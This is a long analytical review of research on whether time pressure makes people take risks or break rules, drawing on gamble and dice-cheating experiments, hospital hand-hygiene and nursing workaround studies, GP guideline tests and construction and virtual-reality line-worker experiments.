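In *The Hare and the Tortoise*, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) found that emphasising speed can lower the quality of the evidence people use, which the model represents as a lower drift. The simplest form of the model assumes that hurrying only lowers people's threshold. A lower threshold means that people accept more mistakes in return for speed, which resembles the trade-off account, while a lower drift means that they are working from poorer information, which resembles attention narrowing.

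The diffusion model explains errors and not violations, because nothing in it stands for knowing a rule and deciding to break it.

Researchers apply the same mathematics to preferences, with the running total representing how strongly a person leans towards one option. A lower threshold makes people act against their preference more often. With the numbers above, someone who would follow a procedure 88% of the time would do so only 73% of the time when hurried, even though they value safety just as much. An observer would see more rule-breaking and might conclude that the person had become more reckless. The research on gambles is ambiguous in the same way.

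### Whether a clock makes people take more risk

In an early experiment, reported in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Risky Choice Behavior*, Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between pairs of gambles that could win or lose. People took less risk when they had only 8 seconds, and they spent more of their time looking at how much they might lose and how likely they were to lose it. Payne and colleagues report that they also spent less time on each item. These results fit the idea of filtering, if people short of time treat possible losses as the most important information.

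Later experiments separated gambles in which people could only win from gambles in which they could only lose. With time to think, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. For example, many would take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100, but would take an even chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $50. This is the reflection effect from prospect theory, an influential account of how people make risky choices.

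Experiments have variously found that time pressure increases, reduces or does not affect risk-taking for gains. Young, Goodie and colleagues (2012), in *Decision Making under Time Pressure, Modeled in a Prospect Theory Framework*, asked people what certain amount of money they would value as much as a gamble, and found that a time limit made the gambles more attractive. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, found no effect. Kirchler and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, found that time pressure made people more cautious, though they call this result weaker and less robust than their result for losses.

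The last two studies disagree about losses. Kocher and colleagues found that time pressure made people more cautious, whereas Kirchler and colleagues found that it made them take more risk. The Kirchler study is much larger, with more than 1,700 participants in three countries. Its participants had to answer either within seven seconds or after waiting at least seven or 20 seconds, depending on the experiment.

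The forced wait may account for part of the disagreement. Kocher and colleagues compared hurried people with people who were free to take their time, while Kirchler and colleagues compared them with people who had to wait. Both results could be true if a compulsory pause makes people more careful about losses. In that case, much of the difference in Kirchler and colleagues' larger study would be due to the pause rather than the hurry.

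The conflict over losses matters most for rule-breaking, because a worker who is behind schedule is usually choosing between losses. Following the procedure brings a fairly certain loss, finishing late, while taking the shortcut will probably bring no loss but could bring a large one. Time pressure should make the shortcut more tempting if Kirchler and colleagues are right about losses, and less tempting if Kocher and colleagues are right.

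Kocher and colleagues found that, in gambles that could either win or lose, hurried people could become more averse to losses and also keener on gains, depending on how the experimenters framed the gamble. In the larger study, Kirchler and colleagues tested loss aversion in only one of their experiments and found no significant effect of time pressure.

Participants in most of these studies saw the odds written down. Workers more often learn the odds of an accident from experience, mostly by taking risks without having one. In *Rapid Makes Risky*, Madan, Spetch and Ludvig (2015) had people learn the payoffs of risky options by trying them repeatedly, and found that time pressure made people choose them more often. This is closer to how people learn about risk on a building site, but participants still had only small sums to lose.

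Part of the confusion probably comes from mistaking careless choices for a change in appetite for risk. Suppose a person with enough time would take the riskier of two gambles in 20% of choices, but under a tight limit guesses at random in half of them. They will then take the riskier gamble in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35% of choices, and will seem bolder. If they would normally take the riskier gamble 80% of the time, the same amount of guessing would lower that to 65%, and they would seem more cautious. The direction of the apparent change depends only on which gambles the experimenter chose, because time pressure causes the same guessing in both cases.

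Guessing alone can only move people's choices away from their usual preference and toward an even split. Most people avoid risk when they stand to gain, so guessing should make them look bolder, as Young and colleagues found. It should make people who usually take risks with losses look more cautious, as Kocher and colleagues found. Kirchler and colleagues found the opposite in both cases, and they estimated noise in people's choices separately from preference, so guessing is unlikely to explain their results.

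In *Distinguishing Three Effects of Time Pressure on Risk Taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) set out to separate three possible effects: less consistent choices, a real change in how much risk people want, and a switch to a simpler strategy. The clearest effect they found was that people chose less consistently, with little evidence of a general change in their appetite for risk. This seems the safest reading of the literature as a whole, because a general change in preference should have shown up in the same direction more often.

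Even clear results from these gambling experiments would leave the trade-off account largely untested. That account depends on the risky method being faster, not on any change in how people feel about risk. At work, a deadline limits the time for doing the job, so a risky method is attractive because it saves time. The experiments limit the time for deciding, and the risky gamble takes no less time to choose than the safe one.

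### Whether a clock makes people cheat

Gambles involve risk but no rule to break, so psychologists studying hurry and deliberate rule-breaking have mostly used games in which people can earn more by lying. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, had students privately roll a die under a cup and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. The experimenters couldn't tell whether any one student had lied, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a group average well above that shows that some students did.

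Each of the two experiments had 72 participants. In one, students rolled a die three times and were supposed to report only the first roll. The extra rolls gave them an excuse, because someone who rolled a 2 and then a 5 could tell themselves that the 5 was nearly the result. If everyone had reported their highest roll, the average would have been 4.96. Students who had to report within 20 seconds reported an average of about 4.6, compared with about 3.9 for those without a limit. In the other experiment, students rolled once and the limit was eight seconds. The hurried group averaged about 4.4 and the unhurried group about 3.4, which is close to what honest reports would give.

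Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people automatically serve their own interests and need time to restrain themselves. They added that time is not enough when people have a ready excuse, since the unhurried students who rolled three times also seem to have cheated a little. If they were right, time pressure would make people break rules even when doing so saved no time.

The difference in the single-roll experiment was about one point on the die. With 36 people in each group, the difference between two honest groups would have a standard error of about 0.4, so the gap was about 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant, but not by much. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the original data with Bayesian methods in *Does Honesty Require Time?* and judged the evidence weak.

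They then ran two preregistered replications of the single-roll experiment. In the first, with 428 participants, time pressure did not increase cheating, and the data were about 16 times as likely if it had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. Because they had tested people in large groups, unlike the original team, they ran the experiment again in small groups with 297 participants. Time pressure again did not increase cheating, and the data were nearly ten times as likely if it had no effect. Together, the replications had about ten times as many participants as the original, so they deserve considerably more weight.

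A meta-analysis, *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019), gave more support to the original claim. It combined 73 results from 12,711 people on whether they lied, and 50 results from 6,473 people on how much they lied. Pushing people to rely on intuition made more of them lie when the lie hurt nobody in particular, such as when the money came from the experimenters' budget. The log odds ratio was 0.38, which would raise the share of liars from, say, 30% to about 39%. There was no significant effect when the lie hurt a specific person.

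That result doesn't cancel out the failed replications, because time limits were only one of the ways the experiments encouraged intuition. Other experiments gave people something to memorise, tired them out with an earlier task, or told them to rely on their intuition. A memory load could make people less honest even if a time limit doesn't. Köbis and colleagues, who include Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer, also warn that results varied widely between experiments and that few experiments had an identifiable victim.

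Other evidence suggests that hurried people are more honest. In *Time Pressure and Honesty in a Deception Game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2019), 1,389 people played a game in which a player could gain by sending another player a false message. Those who had to decide quickly told the truth more often than those who had to wait. As in the gambling study with a forced wait, the comparison doesn't show what people would have done at their own pace.

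Lohse, Simon and Konrad (2018), in *Deception under Time Pressure*, suggest that such results arise because people need a moment to realise that they can cheat. They found evidence that hurried people were more honest partly because some had not yet noticed the opportunity. Narrowed attention helped people follow the rule here, but it would be less likely to help a nurse or a roofer who has known for years which steps can be skipped.

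The dice and deception experiments give little reason to think that a time limit makes people dishonest in general. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a student with eight seconds can report the true number as quickly as a false one. The trade-off account predicts no effect in that case, and the two large replications found none. A fairer test would make the honest answer or the safe method slower than the alternative, as it usually is at work. Virtual-reality tests of line workers come closer to this.

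## Hospital staff short of time

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands when entering or leaving a patient's room. This takes time, unlike telling the truth in the dice experiments, so staff in a hurry can save time by skipping it. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) examined how often 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals followed the rule, on more than 13.7 million occasions. They estimated that compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. It is less clear whether staff skipped hand cleaning because they were short of time or because they were tired.

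### Clean hands over a 12-hour shift

The data came from Proventix, a company that helps hospitals improve hand hygiene. Staff wore radio badges, and units on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read them. According to Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds*, the system checked whether people cleaned their hands within a set number of seconds of entering and leaving a room. Nurses made up 65% of the sample and physicians 4%.

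A badge reader doesn't measure how well someone washed, and it would miss gel from a pocket bottle. These gaps are unlikely to have produced the fall, because they should affect the first hour of a shift about as much as the last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* reports that the staff knew the guidelines and knew that the system was monitoring them. Few can have skipped the step out of ignorance, though some may have forgotten it.

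The Pharmaceutical Journal gives the compliance rate as 42.6% in the first hour of a shift and 34.8% in the last. Staff therefore missed 57% of the occasions even in the first hour. If compliance fell steadily from there, they missed about 61% over the whole shift, and keeping everyone at the first-hour rate would have prevented only about one in 16 of those omissions. Whatever builds up during a shift therefore explains only a small share of them.

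Dai and colleagues also estimated how many infections the fall in compliance causes, but these figures should be treated with more caution. They relied on a Swiss study in which each extra percentage point of compliance went with 3.9 fewer infections per 1,000 patients. Newswise reports the result as 600,000 extra infections a year in the United States, and Knowledge at Wharton as up to 1.2 million. The smaller figure probably uses the average shortfall over a shift, which is half the final one if compliance falls steadily. The full fall of 8.7 points, at 3.9 infections per point, comes to 34 extra infections per 1,000 patients. Knowledge at Wharton also reports that about one patient in 20, or 50 per 1,000, gets an infection in hospital. The larger estimate therefore implies that a modest rise in hand cleaning would prevent two-thirds of hospital infections, which is hard to believe.

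### Separating fatigue from hurry

Dai and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation, arguing that controlling one's own behaviour draws on a limited mental resource, which a demanding job uses up over the day. The badges did not measure mental resources, but some results point to tiredness. Staff complied more after a longer break between shifts. Among those who had worked more hours in the previous week, compliance fell more steeply during a shift, and a longer break raised it more. Time off does not reduce the number of patients waiting on the ward, so a shortage of time would not explain why staff came back more compliant.

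Compliance with hand hygiene fell faster when the work was more intense, but this is harder to interpret because busy staff have less time for each patient and also tire sooner. Comparing busy and quiet hours at the same point in a shift, among people who had done the same amount of work up to then, could help separate these effects. If time pressure rather than fatigue caused the drop, staff should clean their hands more often as soon as the ward goes quiet.

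The end of a shift is also a deadline of sorts. *Infection prevention behaviour among hospital nursing staff* (Arvidsson, Lindberg and Skytt, 2025) reports on focus groups with 27 nurses and assistant nurses in Sweden. One nurse described not wanting to leave work for the next colleague, so she did things as fast as she could, perhaps at the expense of hygiene. If that feeling is common, the last hours of a shift are hurried as well as tiring. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton that the time of day did not drive the fall in hand-washing over a shift, but that does not rule out a rush to finish, which would come at the end of a night shift too.

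On the other hand, the start of a shift can be busier than the end. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (*I know I shouldn't but …*, 2025) observed nurses on six wards in two Australian hospitals, where the heaviest medication work came in the morning, just after handover. If American wards ran to a similar timetable and hurry were the main cause of poor hand hygiene, morning staff should have had the worst hand hygiene early in their shift. But the caregivers in Dai and colleagues' study had their best hand hygiene in the first hour. This favours fatigue as the explanation, though the evidence is indirect because the Australian study covered other hospitals and a different task.

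Appointment times measure hurry more directly, because they show when a doctor is running late. *Physicians under Pressure*, a study of antibiotic prescribing in England, cites work by Neprash and Barnett on opioid prescriptions. The likelihood of prescribing an opioid rose by 33% of its average over the workday, and by 17% when appointments ran late. This suggests that both fatigue and hurry matter. However, doctors tend to fall further behind as the day goes on, so the 17% figure isolates the effect of hurry only if it compares late and punctual doctors at the same hour. Prescribing an opioid also does not necessarily break any rule.

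The hand-hygiene record is thus stronger evidence about fatigue than about time pressure. Isolating the effect of time pressure requires an experiment that changes only the time available.

### Doctors and a countdown clock

Tsiga, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of time pressure on adherence to guidelines in primary care*, tested how time limits affected whether 34 general practitioners (GPs) in Thessaloniki, Greece, followed guidelines. Each doctor worked through written cases of viral respiratory infection, two with a time limit and two without, and answered questions about what they would ask the patient, examine and recommend. Two experts compared the answers with the Greek national guidelines. Because the same doctors worked under both conditions, in varying order, neither differences between doctors nor a long shift can explain the result.

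The researchers set the limit for each question at one standard deviation below the average time that 12 GPs took in a pilot study, so most doctors would probably want longer. A clock counted down on the screen, and at zero the next part of the case appeared whether or not the doctor had finished.

Under time pressure, the doctors asked fewer of the recommended questions about symptoms (p = 0.019) and did a less thorough examination (p = 0.028). They also gave less lifestyle advice, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05). In particular, they were less likely to ask about disturbed consciousness, to examine the nervous system or to advise the patient to smoke less. They did not order more tests, and their diagnoses were no less accurate.

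The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that skipping questions is safe. The guidelines include the questions about consciousness and the nervous system because meningitis can start with the same symptoms as an ordinary respiratory infection. Every case in the experiment was a routine infection, so a doctor who never checked for meningitis could still get every diagnosis right.

It is hard to say whether the doctors chose to leave these steps out. They felt less confident in their diagnoses under time pressure, which suggests that they knew something was missing, as the trade-off account would predict. But time pressure alone might lower confidence. The screen also moved on whether or not the doctors had finished, so they may have been about to ask some of the missing questions, and in a real surgery they could have kept the next patient waiting.

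Dutch data on real practice give more support to the trade-off account. *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* (van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues, 2009) examined whether GPs depart from guidelines because they have too much work or because the recommended care takes too long. Doctors were less likely to follow recommendations that took extra time and more likely to follow those that reduced the chance of a return visit, according to *GPs balance between professional guidelines and time pressure*, a summary from NIVEL, the research institute involved. The features of the guideline mattered more than those of the doctor.

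NIVEL also reports that GPs who followed the guidelines less were more satisfied with the time they had. Perhaps they had more time because they skipped steps in the guidelines. If so, a survey of how rushed doctors feel could find little rule-breaking among the most rushed, even if doctors break rules to save time.

### Nurses with 20 seconds to decide

A time limit does not always make clinical judgement worse. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2014), in *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations*, tested 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses in a simulated emergency room with a computerised mannequin. A monitor showed breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and level of consciousness. In each of 25 scenarios, participants decided whether the patient was at risk of rapid deterioration. The scenarios came from real patients' records, so the researchers knew each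 patient's outcome. Participants had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 scenarios and no time limit for the other 13.

Participants judged 90% of the easier scenarios correctly with the time limit and 88% without it. For the difficult scenarios, the figures were 39% and 41%. Neither difference was significant. Under the limit, heart rate had much less influence on their judgements, while breathing rate remained the most important sign. Yang and colleagues suggest that the nurses worked faster and concentrated on the most useful information, much as Payne and colleagues' students did with gambles.

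However, the published numbers of judgements imply that 11 of the 12 timed scenarios were easy and one was difficult, while six of the untimed scenarios were easy and seven were difficult. The comparison on difficult scenarios therefore includes only one timed patient. The apparent neglect of heart rate could also be due to the different mix of patients, because the researchers inferred each sign's influence from the judgements people made.

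The difficult scenarios could not have revealed much harm from hurrying, because a nurse who read every sign carefully would usually have been wrong. Yang and colleagues called a scenario difficult when a standard warning score, calculated from the same signs, disagreed with what later happened to the patient. The 20-second time limit was also mild. An experienced ward manager had recommended it as realistic, and Yang and colleagues describe it as enough to complete the task but not generous.

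Time pressure did more harm in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, where participants had to look for answers in the medical literature. The three groups did about equally badly before they could search, but afterwards they got 65% of the questions right under low time pressure, 55% under medium and 41% under high. The nurses in the simulation had all the information on one monitor, whereas these participants had to find it, and they found less when they had less time. Hurry seems most dangerous when people need information that takes time to get, as they usually do when checking a patient's identity or reading a drug chart.

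### The steps that staff drop first

Interviews and observation give a better idea of how nurses choose what to leave out. Debono and colleagues' 2013 review of 58 studies of nurses' workarounds found that nurses were more likely to work around a requirement that seemed less important or useful to them. For example, they skipped identity checks more often on long-term wards, where they knew the patients. Distance also led to workarounds. Some nurses typed in a patient's seven-digit number because it was quicker than wheeling the medication cart to the bedside to scan the wristband, and some recapped used needles because the disposal container was too far away.

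*Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* (Bianchi and Ghirotto, 2021) reports interviews with 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital, who described certain steps as minor enough to skip. One said that 30 seconds "seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". That is fair for a step that comes up often, since 100 such steps in a shift would take 50 minutes. Another nurse insisted that she would never forget hygiene between dressings, blood samples or other invasive procedures. A third said that if a patient fell, she would think of the person before disinfecting her hands.

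Other nurses described something closer to a lapse than a choice. Some went over the shift on the drive home and could not remember whether they had done a particular task. One wondered whether she had disinfected her hands after touching a patient. The Swedish staff also said they broke hygiene rules both consciously and unconsciously. On the same day, the same nurse can decide to save 30 seconds, which fits the trade-off account, and be unable to remember whether she disinfected her hands, which fits attention narrowing.

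The Australian fieldwork is the most detailed, because a researcher followed nurses on 61 shifts or parts of shifts and compared what they did with a map of the official procedure. The rules required nurses to take a computer on a trolley to the bedside, check the patient's identity against the electronic chart and prepare one patient's drugs at a time. Some nurses left the trolley in the corridor and memorised the details. Others prepared drugs for several patients together, stacking the cups and writing bed numbers on alcohol wipes. When a drug required two nurses at the bedside, sometimes both signed for it after preparing it but only one went. However, one nurse said somebody always went with her for the more dangerous or complicated drugs.

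### When everyone can see who is late

The two Australian hospitals also differed in how they flagged overdue medication. At one, an alert appeared next to the patient's name on the main screen, and a staffing book or whiteboard showed which nurse was responsible. Nurses there described stress and a sense of failure, and worried that others would think them lazy or unable to cope. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only after someone opened the patient's chart, and a team shared responsibility for the drugs. Nurses there mostly treated the alert as a useful reminder.

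The drugs had due times at both hospitals, so a due time alone evidently did not produce the stress. The public display probably did, though the hospitals also differed in their software and in how they organised nursing, and the displays were not assigned at random. Managers rarely reprimanded nurses formally for late drugs. Nurses at the first hospital mostly feared what their colleagues would think of them, and that fear could easily be mistaken for time pressure.

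Nurses at both hospitals used workarounds to avoid being late, some of which affected the record more than the care. A nurse could mark an overdue drug as "delayed", which removed the alert. Some nurses gave a drug early and signed for it at the scheduled time. The electronic record then showed the drug as given on time, but a colleague who relied on the record might have given the dose again. The nurses tried to prevent this by telling each other what they had given.

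### Colleagues and managers who look away

Workarounds last because other people go along with them. The 2013 review describes senior staff passing them on to juniors. It also describes nurses taking problems to colleagues they are close to rather than to someone who could fix the cause, partly to protect their reputation for competence. The Swedish staff called compliance a herd behaviour. If they expected a colleague to take criticism badly, they sometimes said nothing or just handed the colleague the missing apron.

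In Australia, nurses who moved between wards adopted each ward's habits. One nurse took it as a mark of respect when a colleague trusted her enough not to watch her give a drug. Participants had some admiration for wards that kept strictly to the rules, but they also described nurses on one such ward working through their breaks and staying late to find the time to follow every rule.

Several nurses believed managers expected them to break certain rules and "turned a blind eye" when they did. A casual nurse gave the example of taking charge of the drug keys, which hospital policy reserved for permanent staff. She said the hospital would send casual staff to run a ward when it needed to, but that she would take the blame if anything went wrong. If she was right, the hospital benefited from the shortcut while the nurse bore the risk, which is a form of production pressure. The managers might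 give a different account.

### Carelessness, or care for the patient

Most of the evidence in the 2013 review suggests that nurses use workarounds to get care to patients on time when the official process makes that difficult, although a participant in one study blamed laziness. The pattern of omissions also counts against simple carelessness, since a careless nurse would have no reason to keep the second check for the most dangerous drugs.

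Sometimes the rule and the patient's safety conflict. Australian nurses left the computer trolley outside the rooms of patients with drug-resistant infections, because wheeling it in and out could spread the bacteria. Leaving it outside made a medication error more likely, so a colleague might stand at the door and read out the chart. One Swedish ward had no gloves in the toilets, so a nurse supporting an unsteady patient had to let go to fetch some or carry on without them.

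Time pressure creates a less clear-cut version of the same conflict. One Australian nurse argued that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, patients would die waiting for their medication. She was surely exaggerating, but a nurse who spends ten minutes on one patient's checks does make the next patient wait. A second check at the bedside may also add little safety unless each nurse checks independently, according to research that Debono and colleagues cite in the 2025 study.

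A good motive does not make a shortcut safe. In one of the studies in the 2013 review, nurses who did not check a patient's identity were significantly more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug. This is a correlation, and rushing might cause both the skipped checks and the errors. But identity checks exist to prevent some of those errors, so it would be surprising if skipping them did no harm. Several studies in the review proposed that workarounds could benefit patient safety, but none had measured such a benefit.

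Debono and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Tucker and colleagues, which found that workarounds for operational failures, such as missing equipment, could lead to better outcomes for patients, while those that avoided a required process were associated with worse outcomes. On that evidence, a nurse who borrows a drug because the pharmacy has not delivered it is easier to defend than one who skips the wristband check because she is behind.

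Nurses may sincerely misjudge whether skipping hand-washing to save time is worth the risk, because they see the benefit more readily than the harm. Getting a drug sooner visibly helps a patient in pain, but an infection appears days later, and no one can trace it to a particular pair of unwashed hands.

The reasons people give are also weak evidence of what caused their behaviour. One Australian nurse said in a private interview that she never used workarounds, but the researcher had seen her use them, and in a group discussion she agreed that they were a normal part of the job. Arvidsson and colleagues warn that their participants may have stressed outside causes over their own motivation. It is more comfortable to blame a lack of time than to admit thinking that something didn't matter. Time pressure may instead have been underreported in Sweden, where two wards declined to take part because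 they were too busy.

### Giving staff more time

If a shortage of time causes omissions, adding time should reduce them. The best-studied way to add time is to lengthen doctors' appointments. Tsiga and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and colleagues in which doctors with longer consultations gave more advice on smoking and alcohol. The Greek doctors cut advice on smoking, among other things, when they were under time pressure, so the two results support each other.

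A 2009 review by Wilson and Childs found that even large changes in appointment length had little effect on prescribing, referrals, investigations or repeat visits. It covered only a few studies with weak methods, so Tsiga and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. Still, its finding on investigations matches the Greek experiment, where time affected how much the doctors asked and advised but had little effect on which tests they ordered.

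Evidence on longer appointments has little bearing on nurses, who are often short of time because they have too many patients. Extra staff would give each nurse more time but would also reduce fatigue and interruptions, so if compliance rose, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Longer breaks between shifts would target fatigue more directly. In Dai and colleagues' data, longer breaks were associated with better hand hygiene, but the hospitals did not assign the breaks at random.

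Dai suggests reminding staff about hand hygiene towards the end of a shift. A hospital could test this cheaply with the badge system. A prompt at the door should help much more if staff are forgetting to clean their hands than if they are choosing to save the 30 seconds. A hospital could instead shorten the task, for instance by moving the dispenser to where staff already stand. This should help most if staff are trying to save time.

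## Construction crews behind schedule

A construction crew that hurries is more likely to have to fix its mistakes than a nurse who skips hand-washing to save 30 seconds. If an inspector finds a wall out of line or a weld that won't hold, the crew has to redo the work. Hurrying can therefore put the crew further behind, which gives it a reason to hurry more.

Han, Saba and colleagues modelled how delays and production pressure reinforce each other in *Toward an Understanding of the Impact of Production Pressure on Safety Performance in Construction Operations* (2014). They use "production pressure" narrowly to mean pressure to work faster. When a project falls behind, managers push the crew to make up the time. Workers in a hurry make more mistakes and work less safely. The mistakes lead to rework, which adds to the delay and the pressure. ISHN's *Deadlines can erode safety and promote risk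 taking* summarizes the research and concludes that managers should consider safety when they plan schedules and quality control, instead of treating it separately.

### How hurrying can make a delay worse

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose a crew does 100 units of work a week and has to redo 5% of them, so it finishes 95, which is what the plan requires. Then a storm puts the crew 20 units behind, and the foreman pushes it to do 110 units a week. If the crew still had to redo only 5%, it would finish 104.5 units a week and catch up in a little over two weeks. But haste raises the share it has to redo to 15%, so the crew finishes only 93.5 units and ends the week 21.5 behind. If the foreman then demands 120 units and the share rises to 25%, the crew finishes 90 and is 26.5 behind.

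A crew that hurries to complete 110 units a week instead of 100 gets more done overall only if it has to redo less than about 13.6% of its work. If inspectors find the faults weeks later, the foreman at first sees only the higher output, and he may conclude that pushing the crew works.

Rework also exposes people to danger for longer. To finish 950 good units, a crew has to attempt 1,000 if it redoes 5% of them, as at its normal pace, but about 1,118 if it redoes 15%. If every attempt carries the same small chance of injury, injuries rise by about 12% even if nobody takes a shortcut. A link between delays and accidents therefore does not by itself show that hurried builders break safety rules.

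Crews may also learn from this loop which shortcuts to take. If they skimp on the work itself, they will probably have to redo some of it. A roofer who doesn't clip on his safety line saves time and suffers no consequences unless he falls. A crew that learns from experience might therefore stop taking shortcuts on quality but keep taking them on safety.

Accidents also add to schedule pressure, because they stop work. *System Dynamics Analysis of Construction Safety Risk considering Existing Railway Lines*, which models construction next to working railways, includes this effect and an opposing one, in which accidents lead a company to spend more on training, supervision and protection. A manager can end the pressure by moving the completion date or dropping part of the work.

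Han and colleagues built their model with data from a single construction site and concluded that delays and rework were the critical factors in accidents on that project. Such a model can show what would happen if pressure made people work less safely. It is a much weaker test of whether pressure does so, because the model includes that link as an assumption, and many other sets of assumptions could probably reproduce the records of one site.

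### Moving live power lines in virtual reality

An experiment can directly test the link between pressure and unsafe work, and virtual reality lets researchers do this safely. In *Neurophysiological evaluation of workers’ decision dynamics under time pressure*, Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh (2022) simulated an electrical line worker's task of replacing a pole while the power lines are live. Their 33 participants were civil engineering and construction students with an average of a year and a half of industry experience.

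Each student wore a headset and stood in a real bucket, the kind that lifts line workers to the top of a pole. They had insulating gloves, a harness and a real hot stick, an insulated pole for handling live lines. They had to move three lines from the old pole to the new one and remove some insulating covers. If they came too close to a line, they saw and heard an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge that can burn or kill.

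The students did the job three times, first at their own pace. In the next two rounds, they had ten seconds less than they had taken the first time. In one of these, which came second for some students and third for others, they also had to listen to a series of numbers and say "yes" whenever a number matched the one two places earlier. The students could earn extra money by finishing on time and, in the round with the numbers, by answering accurately.

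Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh report that performance fell by 13% with the time limit alone and by 42% with the memory task as well. However, their score counts more than safety errors. In the first round, the only possible error was an arc flash. With a time limit, finishing late also counted as an error, and in the memory round, so did any wrong answer. If the 13% means percentage points, it amounts to about four extra errors among 33 people, all of which could have been late finishes. They write that arc flashes became more common under stress, but they publish only the combined score, so the size of the increase is unclear.

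### Where the students looked

The most direct evidence on attention comes from the headset's eye-tracker. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Cognitive Demand on Line Workers' Risk-Taking Behaviors*, Pooladvand, Kiper and colleagues used it to compare how long students looked at the power lines with how long they looked at everything else.

| | Time limit | Time limit and memory task |
|---|---|---|
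| Average time looking at the lines | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Average time looking at the surroundings | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Share of the total spent on the lines | 63% | 62% |

The researchers took the longer time on the lines as a sign that stressed people have limited attention and focus most of it on the hazard. But they don't report the same comparison for the round without a time limit, so the students may have divided their attention the same way when they weren't in a hurry. If a heavier load narrows attention further, adding the memory task should have made the students concentrate more on the lines, but it didn't.

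The students also had to move the lines, which were themselves the hazard. If pressure makes people concentrate on the central task, as Easterbrook argued, it would have kept the students' attention on the lines. Narrowed attention therefore doesn't explain the arc flashes well, unless the students were looking at the lines but misjudging the distance. A better test would put a second hazard, such as a damaged crossarm, off to one side and count how many people noticed it with and without a time limit.

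### What the students were worried about

Physical measurements showed that the students were under some strain. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, was significantly higher with the time limit than without it. Average heart rate rose from about 90 to 95 beats a minute, but not significantly. Pooladvand and colleagues concluded that the students felt more stress but no more danger. Two measurements are weak evidence for that, since a pulse rises for many reasons. The round without a time limit also always came first, so the students may have sweated more in the later round simply because they had been wearing gloves and a headset for longer.

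The brain scans are weaker evidence about time pressure than their prominence in the research suggests. The students wore a cap that measured blood oxygen in five regions of the brain. With the time limit alone, no region differed significantly from the first round, but four did when the students also had the memory task. So the clearest changes came from doing two things at once rather than from hurrying.

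The interviews fit the trade-off account. The students said that the thought of losing the extra money stressed them, not the possibility of a fatal accident. Some of those who caused an arc flash or performed worse said that they had relied on the protective equipment and chosen to take a risk by speeding up.

But the students in the experiment could earn real money and faced only a simulated arc flash. The loss from an accident in the trade-off formula was therefore close to zero, so a student who cared only about the money should have hurried even if a flash was quite likely. A line worker has far more reason to slow down, because a real flash could kill him.

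The students who chose to speed up may not have chosen to get too close to the line. A long pole is harder to control when swung faster, so someone may touch a line while trying to keep clear of it. Going faster than the safe method allows would be a violation, but touching the line would be a slip. Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh count the arc flashes as a result of risk-taking without separating violations from slips.

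They also believe that the protective equipment was partly to blame. According to the theory of risk compensation, people who feel better protected take more risks. In earlier work they describe, people doing a simulated roofing job took more risks, such as leaning over the edge, when they had more protection. But the students in the power-line experiment had the same equipment in every round, so the researchers could not test whether it made the students respond worse to time pressure.

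A good way to test the trade-off account would be to change the bonus while keeping the time limit the same. If students moved the lines more carelessly for $50 than for $5, they were probably weighing the money against the risk. If the bonus made no difference but a shorter limit did, clumsiness or poor attention would be a more likely explanation.

In a driving study cited by Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh, Dogan and colleagues found that drivers under time pressure neglected both safety and saving fuel, and concentrated on finishing the journey sooner. This points towards goal shielding, in which someone pursues one goal at the expense of all others, but a driver who had weighed the options would do the same, because careful driving and economical driving are both slow.

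### What surveys add

The largest body of survey evidence is a meta-analysis of 203 samples with about 186,000 workers. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) found that people in more demanding jobs tended to be more burned out, and that burned-out workers tended to work less safely. But the demand that most consistently accounted for the results was risks and hazards, which is different from having too little time. The meta-analysis is better evidence that bad working conditions and unsafe behaviour go together than that deadlines cause people to break rules.

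In *How Work Intensification Relates to Organization-Level Safety Performance*, Bunner, Prem and Korunka (2018) studied something closer to time pressure. Work intensification means that employees have to do more and more in the same time, or the same amount in less time, over months or years. The researchers surveyed safety engineers and managers at 122 Austrian companies with high accident rates. Where work had intensified more, employees followed safety rules less and did less voluntary safety work, such as attending meetings or helping colleagues work safely.

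Bunner and colleagues' analysis suggests that part of the connection runs through what employees believe the company values. This is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where participants usually infer nothing about priorities from a time limit. When a site manager tells a crew to hurry, the crew may also conclude that he won't mind a missing guardrail. They then expect a smaller penalty for a shortcut, which makes taking one more attractive however much time they have. However, Bunner and colleagues surveyed the companies only once, and a company with little interest in safety might also work its employees harder without either causing the other.

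In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) use "production pressure" broadly to mean an emphasis on output, which a company can have even when it is ahead of schedule. They surveyed American workers in various jobs twice, a month apart, and analyzed data from 176 of them. Workers who reported more production pressure also reported more cognitive failures (lapses of memory, attention or action at work). Those with more lapses reported more injuries a month later. The link between pressure and lapses was stronger in workplaces where people worried about losing valued features of their jobs.

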